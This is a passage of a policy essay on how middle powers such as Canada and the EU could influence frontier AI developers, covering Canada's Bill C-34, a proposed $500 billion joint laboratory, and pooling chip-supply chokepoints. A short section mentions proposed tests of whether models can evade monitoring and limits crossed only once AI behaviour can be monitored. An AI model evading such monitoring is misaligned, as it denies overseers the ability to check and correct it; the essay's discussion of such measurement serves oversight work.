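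OpenAI has a reason to guard the records, because they could help the people suing it. It offered Canada inexpensive changes but resisted disclosures that might prove very expensive. This gives governments reason to doubt that a developer would voluntarily explain a serious accident.

The lawsuit may still put useful pressure on OpenAI. The White House asked American developers to keep new models from British testers, but stopping a case before a federal judge would be much harder. OpenAI also faces pressure within the United States, where Florida sued the company and Altman in June for failing to warn users about ChatGPT's dangers, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). So if OpenAI tightens its practices again, it will be difficult to tell how much Canada contributed.

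### The bill that followed

Despite OpenAI's promises, ministers introduced the Safe Social Media Act on 10 June, which covers chatbots as well as social media. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to break off a conversation if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person can respond. It would also create a Digital Safety Commission with the power to inspect and fine companies.

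The bill would not require chatbot operators to alert the police, although a failure to do so caused the dispute. Operators would only have to be open about their thresholds for reporting users in a crisis, according to the Government of Canada (2026), although ministers could require further measures by regulation. A good argument for this restraint is that many people confide violent thoughts to a chatbot without meaning to act on them, and a strict duty would encourage companies to send these private conversations to the police. Geist had argued in February for more transparency instead of compulsory reporting.

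Disclosure could still change what OpenAI does. For now, the company can change its criteria again without telling anyone. If it had to publish them, outsiders could compare them with Google's or Anthropic's, and a company with unusually lax criteria would have to defend them.

The bill is not yet law. By 5 December the Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. Most of the debate concerns a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Geist (2026) objects in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the government has left dozens of important questions to later regulations.

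An American objection is a more serious risk. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, which fell mainly on American technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A child safety law is harder to attack than a tax, and American states are bringing similar complaints against OpenAI. But fines on American companies could provoke the same reaction.

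### How far the example extends

The contact points barely count as safety influence. Telling the police about a user is a safeguard against misuse, but OpenAI could set up the contact points without retraining a model, repeating a test or losing sales. Postponing a release would cost it revenue in every country and let competitors get ahead, and two days of criticism from Ottawa would be unlikely to persuade it to do that. Canada's bill would not help, because it covers chatbots that the public can use, not models that a developer is still training or keeps for its own staff.

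Public anger also comes too late for some risks. Canadian ministers could make a specific demand because a known failure had preceded a tragedy. Before a developer releases a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, there are no victims and often no public evidence of danger. Testers need early access to the model to find such evidence, and Canada's institute is not known to have that access.

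Nor would the remedy work for downloaded open-weight models, because their developers cannot see the conversations they would have to report.

### Carney and the middle powers

Prime Minister Mark Carney has made cooperation among middle powers a theme of his foreign policy. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he argued that countries like Canada must act together. On AI, he wanted to work with other democracies so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the largest cloud companies. The American order against Anthropic in June gave other governments a reason to listen. *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) links Carney's visit to Europe that September to the search for a way around American decisions.

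The results so far are mostly agreements to cooperate. In October, Canada concluded an "alliance for the future" pact with the European Union at a summit in Montreal, though it is unclear whether the pact deals with frontier models. Canada signed the Paris Call in November. Cohere signed its merger agreement during the week of Carney's September trip, but the two companies had announced their plan in April, so the trip cannot have caused the merger. A joint laboratory is still only a proposal.

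As far as is publicly known, none of this has led a frontier developer to change a test, a safeguard or a release. Carney's partners might do better with a narrow request like the one that worked in February. If ten governments together asked OpenAI to publish its criteria for police referrals, the company could easily comply and would find it awkward to refuse.

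## Proposals for a joint frontier model or joint supply-chain leverage

No middle power can easily pay for a frontier developer alone, but a group of rich democracies might be able to. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), published days after the June order against Anthropic, estimates that a joint developer would cost about $500 billion over four years. A cheaper alternative is for the same countries to pool their control over things American developers need, such as chip-making machines and memory chips. Supporters of both plans mostly want secure access to frontier AI, and have written much less about how either would make developers behave more safely.

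### From importing frontier AI to building it

In *Import Imperatives* (6 February 2026), Leicht argued that middle powers were "exceedingly unlikely" to succeed at building frontier AI and should not try. They should instead buy it under long-term agreements between their governments and American developers. He warned that a supplier might raise its prices, ration a scarce service, or cut the customer off completely. Importers could guard against high prices by making it easy to switch suppliers, and against rationing by using data centres in several countries. For a complete cut-off, he suggested secure government computing and a developer like Mistral as a shared European fallback. He called such a cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility.

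A week later, Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argued that middle powers should compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht then became more pessimistic on his blog, *Threading the Needle* (2026). On 3 March, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he asked whether allies could poach a frontier developer, and on 13 May, a month before the American order, he predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

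In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that if frontier AI becomes decisive and America stays unreliable, only a frontier model of their own will protect middle powers. He nevertheless called deals with the United States "our best shot", and told Reed (2026) on 19 June that probably no treasury would agree to pay for one. By October, according to a hostile account by Caffarra (2026), *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, he was proposing that Europe combine its industrial expertise with American developers' models. Leicht therefore moved from favouring imports to favouring a home-built model if importing fails, but never quite called for building one now.

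### Members, organisation and timetable

Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but he doubts they could be relied on to join, because they need American security guarantees. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights.

The laboratory would work like a private company, with about seven founders in charge and offices in several cities. It would buy companies such as Mistral and Cohere for their staff and data, then discard their structures. Each government would appoint a "project czar", a senior politician whose team would help ministers and the laboratory understand each other but would not run the research. The governments would own the company at first, as with the early Airbus, and a member that left early would lose its stake.

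Researchers would start on rented chips and existing public supercomputers. Leicht expects them to produce a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the new data centres opening. A frontier model might come about two years after the launch.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with data centres | $275–300bn |
| Cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and similar compensation | $80bn |
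| Staff | $65bn |
| Rented computing and existing supercomputers | $25bn |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25bn |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13bn |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3bn |
| Total | $486–511bn |

Leicht warns that his computing figures "might be off by a lot". He bases the staff costs on about 3,000 technical employees, plus 150 senior researchers paid $5 million to $8 million a year. The $80 billion is meant to keep the support of voters and industry, and Leicht calls it "a package of bribes". The budget has no separate line for safety testing, though some of the staff would presumably do it.

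### What each member would pay

The project would cost $125 billion a year. Leicht told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion, so by that estimate the price is now close to $600 billion. The shares below use the original figure and assume that members pay in proportion to their approximate GDP in 2025.

| Member | Yearly share if three join | Yearly share if six join |
|---|---|---|
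| European Union | $105bn | $74bn |
| Japan | – | $15bn |
| United Kingdom | – | $14bn |
| Canada | $11bn | $8bn |
| South Korea | – | $7bn |
| Australia | $9bn | $6bn |

With three members, the cost is about 0.5% of their combined GDP, a quarter of what NATO long asked its members to spend on defence. Rich countries could afford that, but it is far more than they spend on AI now. The European Union's yearly share would be more than four times its €20 billion computing programme, which Chatham House puts at about 5% of the $500 billion for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. In a group of three, Canada's yearly share would be about eight times its C$2 billion computing fund. In a group of six, Britain's would be about nine times its AI Hardware Plan. South Korea's gap would be the smallest, with a yearly share twice the state money for its planned frontier project.

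Brookings considers national projects in the low billions too scattered to make much difference, but thinks no coalition can approach American spending. Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion of capital in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. The comparison is a little unfair because those companies serve billions of people, while a new laboratory would have few customers.

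Anthropic is a better comparison. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The joint laboratory would spend about twice that on computing. But if Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would pass the laboratory's whole yearly budget around the middle of 2027. Growth that fast can't last indefinitely, and the laboratory would own chips that stay useful for years, while Anthropic rents its computing. Even so, the laboratory's budget, though very large by 2026 standards, could be ordinary before its first frontier model is ready.

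The hardware estimate has the same problem. Three million Blackwell chips have roughly the computing power of 7.5 million H100s, about two-thirds of what Epoch AI projects OpenAI's three sites in Texas, New Mexico and Abu Dhabi will have in 2028.

### One training run and everything around it

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which reported that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure makes $500 billion seem absurd. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that the count includes the later stages of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and follow instructions.

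An H100 running at ordinary efficiency performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100 hours. At the lowest price Indian suppliers bid, around $1.50 an hour, that would cost roughly $100 million. Isambard-AI in Bristol could perform that many operations in about 18 months, and Mistral's cluster could in about ten months. The joint laboratory's three million chips could do so in less than ten hours.

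Britain or Canada could easily afford one such run. But $100 million is only about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in a single quarter. Much of the rest serves customers, and the joint laboratory could at first do without that part. It could not do without experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers propose improvements and then need computing to find out which ones work. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

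software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Here research labour includes AI agents as well as people. In this model, a laboratory with as much labour as Anthropic but a tenth of its research computing would progress about 35% as fast (0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35). To keep up, it would need six to seven times as much labour. The exponents are assumptions, but any formula in which the two inputs complement each other gives the same kind of answer.

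The low training figure also depends on knowledge that a newcomer lacks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic needs fewer operations because its researchers have found better methods. A coalition with the same computers and older methods would get a weaker model. Leicht proposes closing this gap by hiring people who know the methods, which he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". This could become harder as developers divide their secrets among smaller teams.

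Kaplan's statement covers most but not all Claude models, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the largest, Mythos and Fable, used more. The figure is therefore good evidence that a middle power with the methods could pay to train a model close to the frontier, but weak evidence that it could stay there cheaply, because the next model depends on thousands of experiments that aren't counted as part of the final run.

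Leicht rejects the compromise of a cheaper laboratory that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if the United States withholds its best models, followers will be unable to learn from them and a second-best model will not be enough, and that if it doesn't, other countries can import them. The June order was a short, partial cut-off, which falls between these two cases. A follower's model would help in such a cut-off, but so would a downloaded copy of Kimi.

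### What a joint laboratory could do for safety

A joint frontier model would give member governments control over one frontier developer. Their officials could examine the model throughout its training, see the results of internal tests and refuse to release it. No middle power can do that with Claude or ChatGPT. The coalition would still need a way to pressure Anthropic or OpenAI to change how they behave.

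The coalition's best way to influence frontier developers would be a credible threat to refuse their models. If European businesses could switch to a joint model that was just as good, the Commission could insist on its tests and wait for developers to comply. Unlike Mistral's models, a successful joint model would be better than those anyone can download. The coalition's customers would also be valuable enough that developers would not want to lose them.

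A joint laboratory might also give its members a voice in any agreement to slow AI down. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan replied with different measures, which Faisal summarises as a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Only companies that train frontier models can accept such limits, and leading developers would be unlikely to stop for long while a rival carried on. A joint laboratory near the frontier would therefore have to be part of the deal.

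A laboratory that is still catching up has the strongest reason to refuse a pause. Its governments would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on reaching the frontier, and a common limit might stop their model just short of it. They could demand an exemption until they caught up, and American developers could then demand one too. Joining the frontier would also not be enough to secure an agreement between governments. According to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), global guardrails against loss of control need both American and Chinese support.

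Middle powers have cheaper ways to see what developers do. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. An allied safety institute could ask to be one of these evaluators. Anthropic could later withdraw the access, as it withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers, but asking would cost almost nothing.

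The laboratory could also set an example of caution. Leicht notes that it would not need to chase consumers or please investors, so it could avoid addictive products and spend longer on testing. This advantage might fade once the laboratory needed revenue. Leicht wants the coalition to steer its industries towards the joint model and then sell it worldwide. The laboratory would then face the same pressure to release early as other developers.

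### The race objection and other costs

Opponents of a joint laboratory can object that it would add another competitor to a race that is already too fast. If every delay raises the price, as Leicht estimates, the laboratory's managers would have a reason to hurry. American developers could cite its progress as a reason not to slow down, as they already can with Chinese progress. If the laboratory hired staff from those developers, it would also spread techniques for making models more capable.

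How much competitive pressure a joint laboratory would add depends on how well it does. American companies already compete fiercely with each other and with China, so another developer a year behind them would add little. One that caught up would add much more. But the laboratory would have to catch up to give the coalition a real outside option or an important voice in an agreement, so the coalition could not get these benefits without adding to the pressure.

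The risk of theft is a more certain drawback. The plan would spread staff and data centres across several countries, and Leicht budgets for "somewhat secure" buildings. A thief would need to break into only one of them to copy the weights. The training methods would be worth stealing too, because if a run really costs about $100 million with them, many governments and some criminal groups could afford one.

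The laboratory could give its model away, as Mistral does, but that would make misuse impossible to control. In 80,000 Hours' transcript of the interview, Leicht doubts that the US government would accept open copies of near-frontier models a few months after their release, because terrorists and rogue states would get them and American companies would have only those few months to sell theirs.

Joint ownership would make it hard to decide who can stop a release. Suppose testers in one member country find that a new model helps people make biological weapons. If any government can block the model, safety is well protected, but one government could also hold up the project over jobs or the location of a data centre. If only the founders can block it, the laboratory can move quickly, but the governments have paid $500 billion for a company they can't easily restrain. Leicht leans towards speed,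 since he keeps the czars out of technical operations. A coalition that wanted the laboratory mainly for safety would have to design it differently, perhaps by giving an independent testing body the power to veto releases but no other control.

The United States could end the project early. The laboratory would need Nvidia's chips, and Washington can refuse export licences for them. It would also need American coding agents until it had its own, because agents now do much of the work in frontier laboratories. Leicht warns that the United States could also retaliate with tariffs, or by withdrawing intelligence and military support that Europeans depend on. Or it could persuade one member to leave by offering data centres and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht names Britain as a plausible target. He proposes making members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure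 in advance.

He also proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the laboratory, members would withhold equipment and materials that American chip production depends on. Supporters of the rival plan would make the same threat without building the laboratory.

### How a chokepoint coalition would work

*The Future's Not Set*, a June reply to Leicht, accepts most of his analysis but proposes that middle powers combine their chokepoints before they spend $500 billion. It draws on Judith Dada's *Economist* article, which lists what each country could contribute: chip-making machines from the Netherlands, memory from South Korea, other chip equipment from Japan, energy from Canada and Norway, industrial data from Germany, and talent and security expertise from Britain.

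Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* describes finding a bottleneck between AI progress and its practical effects as the most promising path for a country. But strong positions are hard to create on purpose. Chatham House observes that nobody knows which companies will be as indispensable in the 2030s as ASML is today.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Factories in Taiwan and elsewhere use these machines to make the processors that Nvidia designs. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory. If Washington rejected the coalition's demand, the Dutch government could refuse export licences for new machines and Seoul could limit shipments of memory. Nvidia would soon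 expect to have fewer processors to sell. The coalition would hope that Nvidia, which has more influence in Washington than Anthropic does, would then press the government to compromise.

These two threats would take effect at very different speeds. A chip factory can keep using the machines it has, so a ban on new ones would mainly reduce production in later years, although a ban on spare parts and servicing would hurt sooner. Withholding Korean memory could delay finished processors within months, but South Korea is among the countries Leicht does not expect to join. The American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory, so the United States would not lose its whole supply.

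### Why Washington might not believe the threat

*The Future's Not Set* concludes that ASML, Europe's strongest chokepoint, has produced "almost no real-world leverage" and has mostly attracted American pressure. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China at Washington's urging but has gained no comparable influence over American policy. The United States could answer a Dutch embargo with tariffs, financial sanctions or threats to European security. It could also put pressure on ASML directly, because the company makes important parts of its light sources in San Diego.

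An embargo would hurt the countries that imposed it. SK Hynix would lose its best customers, ASML would lose orders, and Taiwan would suffer in a dispute it did not start. Europe's own data centres would get fewer chips. Customers would look for other suppliers, so the threat would work only a few times. Each government would also be tempted to leave the losses to the others, and Washington could reward whichever one gave in first.

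Pooling leverage helps with some of this. The United States could put heavy pressure on the Netherlands alone, but would find it harder to punish the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together, since it needs all three to make chips. *The Future's Not Set* points out that a joint laboratory would need the same political unity, so countries could try joint leverage first because it is cheaper. They could then build a laboratory if the coalition held together, and would avoid spending $500 billion on one if it collapsed.

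The size of the demand matters as much as the size of the threat. Leicht wants his shield only to persuade Washington to keep allowing chip sales. Washington can agree to continue an existing policy without much embarrassment, particularly if it doubts that the laboratory will succeed. Forcing it to give allies a veto over American models would be much harder.

Some safety demands are also modest. After the White House interrupted British testing in September, a coalition could ask for a lasting promise that Washington will not interfere when developers share models with allied testers. Allies might credibly threaten to delay signing their next agreement on chip supplies until it includes this promise, but nobody would believe a Dutch threat to stop exporting chipmaking machines over a two-week testing delay in London.

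Forethought, a research organisation, also prefers a bargain to an embargo. It proposes that middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed continued access to frontier AI. But it asks what Britain could realistically do if the United States took the help and then refused access. One answer would be for members to release each year's supplies only after the United States had kept the previous year's promises.

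### Access or safer conduct

Most advocates of using supply-chain chokepoints want access to technology. *The Future's Not Set* describes its coalition as a way to obtain frontier models, and Forethought wants access to new technologies, including military ones. Using a frontier model to repair hospital software makes a country safer, but it does not change how the developer tests or releases its models.

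The two aims can also conflict, and a coalition that demanded both guaranteed access and stricter testing would probably have to give one up to get the other. Ministers would be tempted to give up stricter testing, because voters would notice if ChatGPT stopped working but few would notice if OpenAI shortened a test. Ministers would also have less reason to ask for a model to be delayed when they had just fought to receive it.

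Some funders want to use leverage for safety. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million for research and other projects, including some on "using leverage to make AI safer". It describes possible roles for middle powers as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers of agreements. The call for proposals closed in October, so this work has barely begun. No coalition has publicly threatened to withhold machines or memory unless a developer changed a safeguard.

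Middle powers may do better to use their supply-chain chokepoints for verification than for coercion. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying. Countries that make chipmaking machines and memory could report where they sent them, which would help inspectors find large clusters of chips. Neither superpower would have to give in to a threat, because both would already want the agreement to work.

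Kaplan's figure makes even this harder, because a developer that needs only 10²⁶ operations can train on a cluster small enough to hide, as backslashN fears. The commenter who replied thinks the danger depends on how much computing the riskiest abilities require, which may be more than 10²⁶ operations. Research also uses more computing than a single training run and is harder to conceal, and Tadepalli favours rules that restrict such computing.

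Someone would also have to organise the coalition. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help advance cooperation, which other middle powers increasingly consider necessary. Britain has expert testers and will hold the next G20 presidency. But it may have the most to gain from a separate deal with Washington, and it has less to withhold than the Netherlands or South Korea.

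### When each plan would pay

Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment describe four possible futures, which differ in the speed of AI progress and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-weight models. The table adds what each future would imply for the two plans.

| Future | Progress | Gap | Joint laboratory | Pooled chokepoints |
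|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Valuable, but hardest to build | Most valuable |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Best chance of paying off | Useful for bargaining over tiers |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adds little to open models | Helps secure chips to run them |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Poor investment | Modest value |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, and the United States has the reason and the means to restrict them. This scenario would justify Leicht's laboratory, but it is also where the laboratory would struggle most, because American coding agents would be unavailable, the frontier would keep moving further ahead and the US government would worry about every shipment of chips. If progress were slower, the laboratory would have time to catch up, as POSCO did in steel, and the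 large gap would still make success worthwhile.

Winter-Levy and co-authors expect supply-chain leverage to help in almost every future, and to help most where AI most threatens middle powers. That favours starting with chokepoints, because governments have to choose before they know which future they are in. But they judge strategies mainly by access and economic standing. For safety, the gap between open and closed models matters in a different way. When open models are nearly as good as closed ones, a safeguard that allies obtain from Anthropic does little to stop an attacker who can download an open model such as Kimi. When the gap is large, a few companies control the most dangerous abilities, and changing how those companies behave could protect everyone.

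Kimi's short lag suggests that the gap is small for now, but such comparisons leave out unreleased models. Faisal reports that the best result on Anthropic's new chart belongs to a system the company uses internally and has not released. If developers increasingly hold back their best systems, the world could move towards Chokepoint World while public comparisons still show a gap of a few months.
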